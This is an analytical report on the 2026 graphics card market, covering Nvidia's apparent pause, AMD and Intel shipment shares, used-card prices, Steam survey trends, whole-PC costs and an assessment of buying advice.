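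Intel did release the Arc Pro B70, a workstation card with 32 Xe cores and 32 GB of GDDR6. PC Gamer had expected it to use the same chip as the B770 and said it might make more sense than the B770 because Nvidia's cheapest comparable card with 32 GB, the RTX Pro 4500, cost about $2,500 at the time. Intel could charge perhaps $1,500 and still be much cheaper.

A B70 needs as much memory as two B770s. PC Gamer guessed that the B70 would cost $1,500, and at that price a B770 would have to sell for $750 to bring in as much revenue per gigabyte. An RX 9070 XT cost less than that for most of the year, and PC Gamer had expected the B770 to be at best almost as fast as an RTX 5070, so Intel could hardly have charged $750 for it. Expensive memory therefore gave Intel a reason to favour workstation cards. Nvidia had the same incentive with the chip in the RTX 5090.

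Intel's next gaming cards are also uncertain. In April, TweakTown's *Intel reportedly cancels Arc Xe3P 'Celestial' discrete gaming GPUs* covered a report that Intel would skip gaming cards in its next generation and focus on the following one, Druid. TweakTown hoped Intel was only waiting until it could sell an affordable card again, but thought it would be starting almost from scratch if Druid brought no gaming card either. The analyst firm Jon Peddie Research said Intel's strategy clearly shifted in early 2026, away from high-end gaming cards and towards data centres and graphics built into processors.

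Intel, which had no large gaming business to protect, seems to have made a choice similar to Nvidia's reported pause, and for similar reasons.

### Whether AMD or Intel gained from the pause

Jon Peddie Research also estimates how many desktop graphics cards the industry ships each quarter and how the three companies divide the market.

| Quarter | Cards shipped | Nvidia | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
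| October to December 2025 | 11.9 million | about 91% | 8% | about 1% |
| January to March 2026 | 11.8 million | about 90% | 8% | 1% |
| April to June 2026 | 12.5 million | 90% | about 8% | about 2% |
| July to September 2026 | 11.2 million | 89% | 9% | 2% |

(The shares marked "about" follow from the changes that Jon Peddie Research reported each quarter.)

AMD's share hardly moved in the first half of the year, falling by 0.04 percentage points in the first quarter (Peddie, 2026, *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter*) and 0.16 points in the second (Peddie, 2026, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*). It then rose by 0.65 points in the third (Peddie, 2026, *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*). Over the three quarters, AMD gained 0.45 points, Intel gained 0.75 and Nvidia lost 1.2.

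AMD did this without shipping more cards. Its share works out at about a million cards in both the last quarter of 2025 and the summer of 2026, when the whole market was smaller. That fits TechSpot's impression that AMD had not cut its supply, but AMD had not increased it to replace missing GeForce cards either.

Some reports made AMD's progress look much larger. TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back* (2026) compared AMD's 9% share with 5% at the end of 2025 and suggested that a shortage of Nvidia cards caused much of the gain. But Jon Peddie Research had already corrected the 5%. It originally put AMD's shipments for that quarter at 570,000 cards, which Tom's Hardware called the lowest result in the history of AMD's graphics business. PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026) reported that the firm later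 added about 400,000 cards, which raised AMD's share to 8%.

That correction is several times larger than AMD's gain in 2026, so the estimates can't show whether AMD gained half a point or nothing. PC Gamer also noted that the firm had once mistakenly counted Intel data centre chips as gaming GPUs. The estimates can still rule out a large shift to AMD, unless they contain another error as big as the last one.

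Intel's gain is small in absolute terms, from a little over 100,000 cards a quarter to a little under 200,000. It is still surprising, because Arc gaming cards were becoming harder to find. Jon Peddie Research counts workstation cards in the same market, so the Arc Pro B70 may account for some of the gain. Among gamers on Steam, Arc cards had a share of only 0.28% in March.

The estimates also raise doubts about how much Nvidia cut its output. Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million* put total shipments at 24.3 million in the first half of 2026, up from 20.8 million a year earlier. Nvidia's 90% of the 2026 total is almost 22 million cards, more than all three companies shipped together in the first half of 2025. That is consistent with a 30 to 40% fall in Nvidia's output over the same period only if Nvidia was shipping large stocks built up earlier.

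The more modest claim, that Nvidia had cut deliveries to card makers by 15 to 20% by January, doesn't fit the shipment estimates well either. Nvidia's first-quarter shipments were only about 1% lower than the previous quarter's. The German site 3DCenter, quoted by PC Gamer, pointed out that these estimates count deliveries to card makers, not sales by shops. If so, a large cut should be visible in them.

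The leaks may have overstated the cut. Alternatively, Nvidia could have kept the number of cards steady while making some models scarce, by using its memory for 8 GB cards instead of 16 GB ones. But Peddie reported that sales of high-end cards in particular spiked in the second quarter, which doesn't fit a shift to cheaper models.

Peddie theorized that gamers had rushed to buy before prices rose further. But retailers told TechSpot in spring that demand was very weak. Both accounts could be right if card makers and distributors were stocking up and much of what Nvidia shipped was sitting in warehouses. PC Gamer raised the same possibility about the first quarter.

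Shipments finally fell in the third quarter, by 9.9%. They normally rise by 13.6% at that time of year as PC makers and shops prepare for the holidays, according to *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (Peddie, 2026). Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million fewer cards, which accounts for nearly the whole decline.

Peddie mainly blamed the cost of memory and said many people had already bought a card, but also mentioned that GPU supply had tightened and that "no product launches stimulated replacement demand". The pause could have contributed to the last two. Peddie did not estimate how much of the decline came from each cause. The firm expects the market to keep shrinking, from 44.8 million cards in 2025 to 33.6 million in 2028.

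Many gamers who found a GeForce card too expensive apparently bought nothing, even when a Radeon card with the same amount of memory cost $270 less. A shortage of Radeon cards can't easily explain why AMD didn't gain more in spring. If more gamers had wanted an RX 9070 XT than AMD could supply, its price should have risen, but it was 3% lower in the United States in July than in April.

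## The used-card market

Gamers who didn't want to pay 2026 prices for a new graphics card could buy a used one. This had become "an increasingly attractive option" by April, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *How to buy a used graphics card* (2026), although used prices had gone up too. They seem to have risen more slowly than new-card prices, except for a few expensive models.

### How a shortage of new cards reaches used ones

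When new cards are scarce or expensive, more people look for used ones. Tom's Hardware's *Should you buy a used graphics card?* shows this happening in early 2025, when the RTX 5080 and RTX 5090 had just gone on sale in very small numbers. The older RTX 4070 had been selling for around $500 on eBay, but from February its average price rose to more than $600.

The number of used cards for sale also depends on how many owners upgrade. In early December 2024, a few weeks before the RTX 50 launch, eBay users bought as many as 60 RTX 4070s a day, and prices dropped to as little as $200. Tom's Hardware suggested that owners were selling because they planned to buy something faster in January. In 2026, the pause left owners with no Super cards to wait for, and new cards were getting more expensive, so most had little reason to sell. This is probably the most direct way the missing launch affected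 used prices, but the size of the effect is unknown.

The price of the nearest new card limits the price of a used one. In April 2025 a new RTX 5070 cost $550 to $600 and was 18% faster than an RTX 4070, so Tom's Hardware saw no reason to pay a similar price for a used 4070. The limit rises when new cards get more expensive. Smith (2026), writing for a hardware site that earns commission on shop links, found the RTX 5070 Ti at $999 new and about $899 used in March 2026. The used price was about $100 below the new price, which is a normal discount, but still about $150 above the card's MSRP.

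Buyers sometimes pay more for a card on eBay than shops charge. In the month to 11 April 2025, RTX 5070s sold for an average of $816 on eBay, while shops were charging $563. Some buyers must have paid before the shops had stock, or without checking the shops.

### What the eBay tracking shows

*Used graphics card prices rise 5.7% on eBay* (Murtaza, 2026), published on 21 September, reported that used graphics cards had risen in price more than anything else in the wider second-hand market over six weeks of tracking. The RTX 5080 and AMD's RX 7900 XTX, a high-end card from the previous generation, had both risen 27%.

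The six-week eBay period began around 10 August. TechSpot found that new-card prices rose 15% between its July survey and late August, then another 7% by September. If the first rise was steady, about a third of it fell within the eBay period, so new cards rose roughly 12% in those six weeks while used cards rose 5.7%. The comparison is rough because TechSpot covers ten countries and only current models, but used prices apparently followed new ones up at about half the rate.

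One would expect used-card prices to rise later than shop prices. A shop has to pay more for its next delivery, but someone selling an old card has no new costs and usually sets the price by looking at what similar cards sold for recently.

The average also combines uneven increases. If the tracking covered 20 models and counted each equally, the other 18 would have risen by an average of only 3.3%, compared with 27% for the top two. If it covered ten, the other eight would hardly have risen at all on average.

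The RTX 5080 is the easier of the two to explain because shops were still selling it new. Its lowest new price in the United States rose 24% between July and August and kept climbing until October, so used prices rose roughly in line with new ones.

The RX 7900 XTX's price is more surprising. In games the card is about as fast as the new RX 9070 XT, at 124 frames per second against 123, calculated from the prices and frames per dollar that Tom's Hardware published in 2025. But the RX 9070 XT's American price rose by only 9% in August. The older card has 24 GB of memory instead of 16 GB, so AI users may have been bidding for it, although they usually prefer Nvidia cards.

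A small number of sales could also produce a jump like that, because a handful of premium versions can then shift the average. During the 2021 shortage, eBay users bought 1,679 RTX 3070s in about two weeks but only 127 of AMD's top card, the RX 6900 XT, according to Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023).

The 27% increases are good evidence of what buyers paid only if they come from completed sales. Asking prices skew high because the most overpriced cards stay listed the longest. Published prices for the RTX 3090 show how much the distinction matters.

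### Cards for AI and cards for games

| Card | VRAM | Average eBay sale, March–April 2025 | Used prices reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | $2,291 | about $1,650 (May) |
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | $931 | over $750 (March, sold), about $1,050 (May), $1,450 (May, asking) |
| RTX 3080 | 10 GB | $424 | $689 (May, asking) |
| RX 6700 XT | 12 GB | $278 | – |
| RTX 3060 | 12 GB | $259 | $250 (May, asking) |

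The 2025 averages are from Tom's Hardware and were already high because of the shortage after the RTX 50 launch. The 2026 prices come from small websites and are much less reliable.

Stewart (2026) used completed eBay sales to price the RTX 3090, while GPUDojo's *What the AI Boom Did to Used GPU Prices* (2026) used asking prices, which were almost twice as high. RunAIHome (2026), a site for people who run AI models on their own computers, gave a figure in between. The two lower figures lie on either side of the 2025 average, so there is no clear sign that the RTX 3090 had become more expensive by spring 2026.

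RunAIHome's price of $1,650 for a used RTX 4090 seems too low. Leftover new RTX 4090s were on sale for about $2,755 in March, according to Stewart, and for $3,399 in June, according to Digital Citizen's *GPU Prices Remain Under Pressure* (2026). Used ones would normally have cost only somewhat less. RunAIHome also listed the RTX 5090 at its $1,999 MSRP when the cheapest one cost nearly twice as much.

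Among the mid-range cards, the RTX 3060 cost about the same in May 2026 as a year earlier. GPUDojo found only a small price difference between new and used RTX 3060s, so the remaining new ones were probably holding the used price down. The RTX 3080's apparent 63% price increase is unreliable because it compares an asking price with completed sales. Its price on Amazon had also swung by about $300 within weeks.

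Comparing two cards that differ mainly in memory helps separate AI demand from gaming demand. The RTX 3080 Ti is nearly as fast in games as the RTX 3090 but has 12 GB of memory instead of 24 GB. The RTX 3090 cost 25% more at launch ($1,500 against $1,200) and 55% more on eBay in spring 2025 ($931 against $599). Few games need more than 12 GB, so demand from AI users probably explains most of the $332 difference.

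That premium existed before the memory shortage, and it doesn't seem to have grown by May 2026. The RTX 3090 sold for 2.2 times as much as the RTX 3080 in 2025, and GPUDojo's asking prices give a ratio of 2.1. Asking prices overstate what both cards sell for, but the ratio between them should be more reliable. If AI users had been the main cause of rising used prices, the RTX 3090's price should have risen faster than the RTX 3080's. This evidence is weak, and it predates the surge in new-card prices.

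The 2021 shortage was much harder on people who wanted a mid-range card. Cryptocurrency miners could earn money with almost any recent GPU, and the RTX 3060 sold for an average of $909 on eBay, about 2.8 times its launch price. A slow card with 12 GB of memory is of little use to people running AI, which may be why the RTX 3060 was still affordable in 2026.

### What to buy with $400

In June 2026, a buyer with $400 could get a new 8 GB RTX 5060 Ti for $369, according to Digital Citizen. The table compares it with two used RTX 30 series cards.

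| | RTX 5060 Ti 8 GB, new | RTX 3060, used | RTX 3080, used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $369 | about $250 | $424 (2025, sold) to $689 (May 2026, asking) |
| VRAM | 8 GB | 12 GB | 10 GB |
| Speed in games (RTX 5070 = 100) | about 70 | about 45 | a little over 70 |
| Power draw | 180 W | 170 W | 320 W |
| Nvidia frame generation | yes | no | no |
| Maker's warranty | usually three years | mostly expired | expired |

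The RTX 3080 was probably too expensive, since even its 2025 average price was over budget. It also uses 140 W more than the RTX 5060 Ti. For someone who plays 15 hours a week, that adds up to about 109 kWh a year, or $20 at 18 cents per kWh. An older PC might need a stronger power supply as well.

A used RTX 3060 cost about $120 less than a new RTX 5060 Ti and had 4 GB more memory, which helps in games that need more than 8 GB. But it is more than a third slower. The two cards offered nearly the same speed per dollar, and only the new one came with a warranty, so the RTX 5060 Ti was the better choice for most people.

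By the end of November, every new RTX 50 card cost more than $400, and the RTX 5060 cost $460. If the price of a used RTX 3060 had risen by 27% since May, as much as the fastest-rising cards in the eBay tracking, it would have cost about $320. That is 31% less than an RTX 5060 for a card that is 25% slower. Even on this pessimistic assumption, used cards had become better value relative to Nvidia's new ones.

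Used RTX 3060s still had to compete with Intel's Arc B570, which cost $290 new at the time. Tom's Hardware rates the B570 as slightly faster than the RTX 3060. A buyer who could find one in stock had little reason to pay as much for a used RTX 3060, unless their favourite games ran badly on Arc cards.

AMD's RX 6700 XT may be the stronger used option. It has 12 GB of memory, like the RTX 3060, and is noticeably faster in most games. If its price had risen by 27% from the 2025 average, it would have cost about $353. In October, Leroux (2026) wrote in *Are Older AMD GPUs Still Worth Buying?* that AMD's older cards still held up at 1080p and 1440p.

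For buyers with less to spend, *5 Nvidia GPUs That Are Still Worth Buying Used In 2026* (Shahzad, 2026) recommended the GTX 1080 Ti, which cost about $200 in November. The 2017 card has 11 GB of memory and can run games such as *Cyberpunk 2077* at 1080p with medium settings. But Nvidia ended support for it in late 2025, so it will get no improvements for new games.

### The risks of buying used

In July 2026, after prices had risen, *3 Disadvantages Of Buying A Used GPU* (Oliveto, 2026) still advised readers to avoid used cards if they could. Tom's Hardware had given similar advice in 2025, but to people choosing between a used card and a new one at MSRP. By October 2026 new cards cost far more than MSRP, so the extra safety of buying new was much more expensive.

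The risk depends a lot on the card's age. Tom's Hardware considers it almost certain that cards from the RTX 30 and RX 6000 series were used to mine cryptocurrency, often running day and night for months. That can damage the parts that supply power to the GPU and make the memory unstable. Mining stopped being profitable in mid-2022, before the RTX 40 and RX 7000 series came out, so those cards are safer. Rock Paper Shotgun warned that AI work may also have worn out some used cards. Buyers of an RTX 3090 have the most reason to worry, because the card was popular with miners and later with AI users.

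A used RTX 50 card is at most two years old and may still be under warranty. But a few early RTX 5070, 5080 and 5090 cards were made with some of their render output units missing. These units write finished pixels to memory, and a card missing some of them can be 5 to 10% slower. Free software can show how many of these units a card has.

Tom's Hardware recommends testing a used card with a demanding game as soon as it arrives, while watching its temperature and clock speed. Temperatures above 80°C are a bad sign, though new thermal paste and a thorough cleaning sometimes solve the problem. On eBay, a buyer can usually get a refund for a card that doesn't work, even if the seller doesn't accept returns. Someone who pays a local seller in cash can inspect the card first but has little chance of a refund if it doesn't work.

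## How PC gamers and builders responded

Many gamers put off buying hardware in 2026, especially memory and complete PCs. There is less evidence that they stopped buying graphics cards, at least before prices jumped in August. Gamers' comments about the pause are easier to find than evidence of what they did, and the two don't always match.

### What gamers said

*In 2026 there are unlikely to be new graphics cards* (2026), from the German games site Mein-MMO, reported that some players were delighted by the February news and the prospect of a year without new cards. One attraction was that anyone who already owned an RTX 50 card would have a current model for longer. The site also expected no new cards from AMD, but AMD later released two.

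By autumn, published commentary was much gloomier. A columnist complained in TechRadar's *Forget demonic sprites, as a PC gamer my biggest enemy is now* (2026) that Nvidia and AMD had abandoned PC gamers, and called AI data centres the enemy, but had not quite given up hope. In November, TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* raised the concern that 2027 would be a nightmare.

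Columns and forum threads show what people complained about, but not how common those complaints were, because someone angry about prices is more likely to post than someone happy with an old card.

Tom's Hardware polled more than 1,500 of its readers in May, and 60% expected to wait at least two years before building their next PC (Warwick, 2026, *60% of PC gamers have no plans to build a new PC*). Only 25% planned to build one within 12 months, and 10% within three months. Warwick concluded that high prices had paralysed the market.

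That conclusion needs a comparison with a normal year, which the poll lacks. If people build a new PC every five years, about 40% will do so in any two-year period, the same share that planned to in the poll. One reader objected under the article that 40% sounded like the opposite of paralysis. Another kept almost buying an RX 9070 XT but said the obstacle was a 14-year-old case too small for the card, not the price. The respondents were also self-selected readers of a hardware site, so they don't represent PC gamers in general.

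Warwick also compared graphics card prices with those at the peak of the cryptocurrency mining boom. TechSpot had written in April that things were "a lot worse" back then, and the prices support that. New cards cost 16% more than true MSRP on average that month, while in 2021 a used RTX 3060 sold for almost three times its launch price.

### Purchases put off

The best figures on postponed purchases come from *Steigende Hardware-Preise* (2026) by Bitkom, a German technology industry association. It commissioned a representative telephone survey, conducted between mid-May and mid-June, of 1,205 people aged 16 or over, including 663 gamers.

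Nearly half of the gamers (48%) had planned to buy gaming hardware in 2026. About three in four of them (37% of all the gamers) had put off at least one purchase because of higher prices, and the rest (11%) had bought everything as intended.

| Purchase put off because of higher prices | Share of all gamers |
|---|---|
| Memory | 16% |
| Games console | 9% |
| Graphics card | 8% |
| Hard drive or SSD | 6% |

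Twice as many gamers had put off buying memory as had put off buying a graphics card, which fits prices at the time. DDR5 had become several times more expensive, but the average graphics card in Germany, excluding the RTX 5090, cost only 8% more than true MSRP in July.

The 8% probably understates the effect on people who play on PCs. More than half of the people Bitkom interviewed counted as gamers, so the group must include many who play only on phones or consoles and would never buy a graphics card. However, people who postponed a purchase may still buy later. Bitkom also asked only about delays caused by price, so the survey doesn't cover people who were waiting for the Super cards.

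Both polls took place before August, so neither can show how gamers reacted when card prices rose by about a third in three months.

### Fewer new PCs, but not fewer cards

Retailers' accounts from the spring point to a sharp fall in demand, with graphics card sales "well down on typical levels", according to TechSpot.

Industry-wide shipments did not fall with it. Jon Peddie Research's *Q4’25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased* had predicted that the market for PCs and graphics cards would shrink by almost 10% in 2026, because customers who should be replacing their hardware were "holding off". That now looks wrong for graphics cards. Manufacturers shipped about 35.5 million in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 44.8 million in the whole of 2025. For the year to end 10% down, they would have to ship fewer than five million in the last quarter, less than half as many as in any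 earlier quarter of 2026.

For desktop PCs, the prediction may have been too mild. Peddie reported that manufacturers shipped 15.7 million desktop processors in the first quarter and 14 million in the second, a third fewer than in the second quarter a year earlier. For every 100 desktop processors, the industry shipped about 75 graphics cards in the first quarter and 89 in the second.

These figures suggest that some gamers kept their old PCs and replaced only the graphics card. High memory prices gave them a good reason to, because a new PC usually needs new DDR5. But many desktop processors go into office PCs, so gamers can't account for the whole decline. PC Gamer also stressed that the card figures count shipments, not sales, so some of those cards may have been unsold in warehouses.

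### What Steam's survey shows

Steam's monthly hardware survey records what players have in their PCs, so unsold stock doesn't affect it. In November 2025, 2.23% of the PCs surveyed had an RTX 5070 (HotHardware, *GeForce RTX 5070 Cracks Top 10 GPU List In Steam Survey*, 2025). Despite the card's price, its share had risen to 3.91% a year later (Schräer, *GeForce RTX 5070 ist wieder beliebteste Steam-GPU*, 2026).

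The RTX 5070's growth had slowed, though. It gained an average of 0.23 percentage points a month from July to November 2025 and 0.14 points a month over the following year. Growth nearly stopped after the price jumped in August. The card's share of all computers in the survey, including Macs, was 3.56% in both August and October and 3.68% in November.

That comparison leaves out September because the survey results for that month were badly skewed. According to Steam (2026), the RTX 5070's share rose by 2.3 points to 5.86%, and the whole gain had disappeared by October. Gamers can't have bought and discarded that many cards in two months. The share of users with Steam set to Simplified Chinese also rose in September, by 7.4 points. If the rest of the sample stayed the same, more than a quarter of the extra Simplified Chinese users must have had an RTX 5070. Internet cafés with many identical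 PCs could explain this, although the survey can't confirm it.

November's figures are more reliable because the mix of languages barely changed from October. TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) reported that every desktop RTX 50 card among the 15 most common GPUs gained a little share. AMD's most common current card, the RX 9070 XT, had a 1.68% share, less than half the RTX 5070's, even though reviewers had recommended the AMD card for months.

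The survey's VRAM figures are much less reliable. In July, PCGamesN's *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec* (2026) took the rise of 16 GB cards to 25.9% as a sign of growing demand for high-end models. In November, the 16 GB share fell by more than nine percentage points, while the shares of individual cards hardly changed. TechPowerUp suspected that Steam was misreading the amount of memory, as it has before.

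The figures for main memory are more believable. About 37.5% of Steam users had 32 GB in August, and 37.4% had it in November. Gamers seem to have stopped upgrading from 16 GB, at least for those three months, as one would expect when a memory upgrade costs hundreds of dollars.

The survey also shows that some gamers own an RTX 5090, so the cards did not all go into AI workstations. In August, about 0.41% of users had one, compared with 1.62% for the cheaper RTX 5080. Many RTX 5090 owners may have bought theirs in 2025, when the card cost half as much or less.

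### What a whole gaming PC cost

The following estimate is for a mid-range PC with an RTX 5070, 32 GB of DDR5 and a 1 TB SSD. For the graphics card, it uses the lowest US prices from November 2025 and the end of November 2026.

| Part | Late 2025 | Late 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 | $480 | $799 | $319 |
| 32 GB of DDR5 | $72–180 | $360 | $180–288 |
| 1 TB SSD | $80 | $160–400 | $80–320 |
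| Processor, motherboard, case and other parts | $600 | $600 | – |
| Whole PC | $1,232–1,340 | $1,919–2,159 | $579–927 |

The $360 for memory is Warwick's figure. The ranges are based on TechSpot's finding in April that memory and SSDs had at least doubled in price and in the worst cases cost five times as much. The $80 for the SSD and the $600 for the remaining parts are assumptions, as is keeping the price of those parts the same in both years. The memory and SSD prices date from spring, so the total for late 2026 will be too low if those prices kept rising.

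On these figures, the price of the PC rose by 43 to 75%, and the graphics card accounts for between a third and just over half of the increase. In July, when an RTX 5070 still cost $600, the card accounted for only a sixth to a third. For most of the year, until the card caught up in August, memory and storage did more than the card to make a PC like this unaffordable.

Gartner (2026), a market research firm, predicted in February that memory and SSD prices would rise 130% by the end of the year. With that increase, the graphics card would make up about half of the extra cost. The firm expected the average PC's price to rise only 17%, but most PCs have less memory than this one and no separate graphics card. It also forecast that PC shipments would fall 10.4% in 2026 and that entry-level PCs would disappear by 2028.

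Cheaper or newer processors did not bring builders back. Warwick said new models from AMD and Intel had failed to revive the market, and thought the only good news was the occasional bundle of parts at Newegg.

### Warnings from card makers and PC makers

Companies that sell complete PCs could probably get scarce cards more easily than people building their own. But these companies had to price their PCs without knowing what the next delivery of cards would cost.

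By late summer, suppliers were telling gamers and builders to expect worse. James (2026) reported on 24 August, in *The rest of this year is going to suck even harder*, that PC Partner, the large card maker behind Zotac, had warned in its financial results of heavy GPU supply constraints in the second half of the year, and that memory was not the only cause. The fall in card shipments in the third quarter later confirmed the warning.

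On 12 October, an American PC maker warned that "retail GPU pricing is expected to climb significantly", according to TechRadar. The same article cited Benchlife's observation that other graphics card components were getting more expensive too, so cheaper memory alone might not bring prices back down.

A company that sells PCs benefits when customers hurry to buy, so its warning deserves some caution. The company was right about the fastest cards for a few weeks. The RTX 5080 rose from $1,550 in August to $2,000 by the end of October. Most GeForce prices then fell slightly in November, at least in Germany, and in the US the RTX 5070 ended the month at about its October price.

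### Consoles, the Steam Machine and cloud gaming

A games console was the cheapest new alternative, though the same shortage had made it more expensive. Sony's PlayStation 5 with a disc drive cost $500 in the United States in mid-2025, and TechSpot put the increase since then at $150. At about $650, it still cost less than an RTX 5070 alone, and its 30% price rise was smaller than that of the gaming PC in the estimate. But in Bitkom's survey, slightly more German gamers had put off buying a console than a graphics card.

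Valve, the company that runs Steam, released an alternative in mid-2026 called the Steam Machine, a small living-room PC that runs SteamOS, a version of Linux. It contains both main memory and graphics memory, so the shortage affected it in the same way as any other gaming PC. TechSpot wrote in July that it had arrived with "a terrible price tag".

There is no sign of a rush to buy it. SteamOS had about 0.8% of Steam users in August and 0.9% in November, including everyone with Valve's handheld PC, the Steam Deck. Its share rose 0.59 points from October to November, but most of that rise made up for a fall over the previous two months.

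Cloud gaming lets people play without buying a graphics card, because a GPU in a data centre runs the game and sends the picture over the internet. Nvidia's service, GeForce Now, charged about $20 a month for its top tier in the United States in 2025. At that rate, the $799 price of an RTX 5070 would pay for about 40 months, and that price excludes the rest of a gaming PC. Players still have to buy their games, need a fast and stable connection, and have no hardware to resell. The top tier also limited most subscribers to 100 hours a month, or about three hours a day.

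### Nvidia's offers to gamers

In August Nvidia sold some cards at MSRP to attendees of QuakeCon, an annual gaming convention in Texas. TechRadar's *More hefty GPU price hikes are rumored* reported on 6 August, the opening day, that visitors to the GeForce booth could buy Founders Edition RTX 5070, RTX 5080 and RTX 5090 cards.

Compared with the lowest American shop prices that month, a buyer saved about $250 on an RTX 5070, $550 on an RTX 5080 and $2,900 on an RTX 5090. The saving on the RTX 5090 would have covered a flight to Texas several times over, or given a reseller a large profit.

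TechRadar called the sale a rare chance but guessed that the cards would sell out within minutes. The sale could do almost nothing for gamers in general. Nvidia shipped roughly ten million desktop cards between July and September, so even 5,000 cards at QuakeCon would have been one in every 2,000. The sale shows that Nvidia could still offer its own cards at launch prices when it chose to, in the same month that the average shop price of a GeForce card rose 19%.

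Nvidia also offered DLSS, a set of AI tools that fill in parts of the picture, or whole frames, that the GPU has not computed. In November it presented the latest version, DLSS 5, as running on RTX 50 cards and RTX Spark laptops. Better software can make an existing card more useful, which matters more in a year without new ones. But it can't add VRAM, and frame generation often fails on 8 GB cards because they have too little, so the owners with the most reason to want help from software were among those least able to use it.

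### Whether the buying advice was good

In April, TechSpot advised people with an adequate card not to rush to buy another. It told those who badly needed one, or were building their first PC, that they couldn't just wait for prices to improve. Its advice in July was more urgent. It said anyone who had to buy should do so "sooner rather than later", while everyone else should keep their card until a new generation arrived (TechSpot).

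| Lowest US price found | April | July | End of November | Extra cost of waiting from July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5050 | $290 | $290 | $450 | $160 |
| RTX 5060 | $330 | $340 | $460 | $120 |
| RTX 5060 Ti 8 GB | $390 | $360 | $479 | $119 |
| RTX 5070 | $630 | $600 | $799 | $199 |
| RTX 5080 | $1,300 | $1,250 | $1,799 | $549 |

(The November prices of the RTX 5060 Ti, RTX 5070 and RTX 5080 are sale offers.)

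For people who needed a card, the advice was right both times. Buyers who waited from April to July paid the same or up to $50 less, but those who waited beyond July paid at least a third more for any card in the table.

TechSpot told everyone else that if prices were going to stay high, they might as well wait until the same money bought a faster card. That could still turn out well for people content to wait for the RTX 60 series, probably until 2028, but it worked out badly for those who thought they could wait and then changed their minds in autumn. TechSpot knew in July that shops were paying more for new deliveries, so it could have told anyone who expected to upgrade within a year to do it at once.

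In the summer, TechRadar's *Another rumor suggests big GPU price hikes are coming* recommended buying immediately, before prices rose again. Readers who did so before the August increases avoided the higher prices.

In autumn, TechRadar's *Grab a decent GPU deal now* (2026) strongly advised against waiting for Black Friday, the sales at the end of November. Whether that was good advice depended on the card and the month. Waiting from the end of October would have saved a buyer about $200 on an RTX 5080, and the cheapest RTX 5090 fell by $2,900 between October and the end of November. An RTX 5070 cost around $800 either way. But the RTX 5050, the card for people with the least to spend, rose from $310 in September to $450 after Black Friday.
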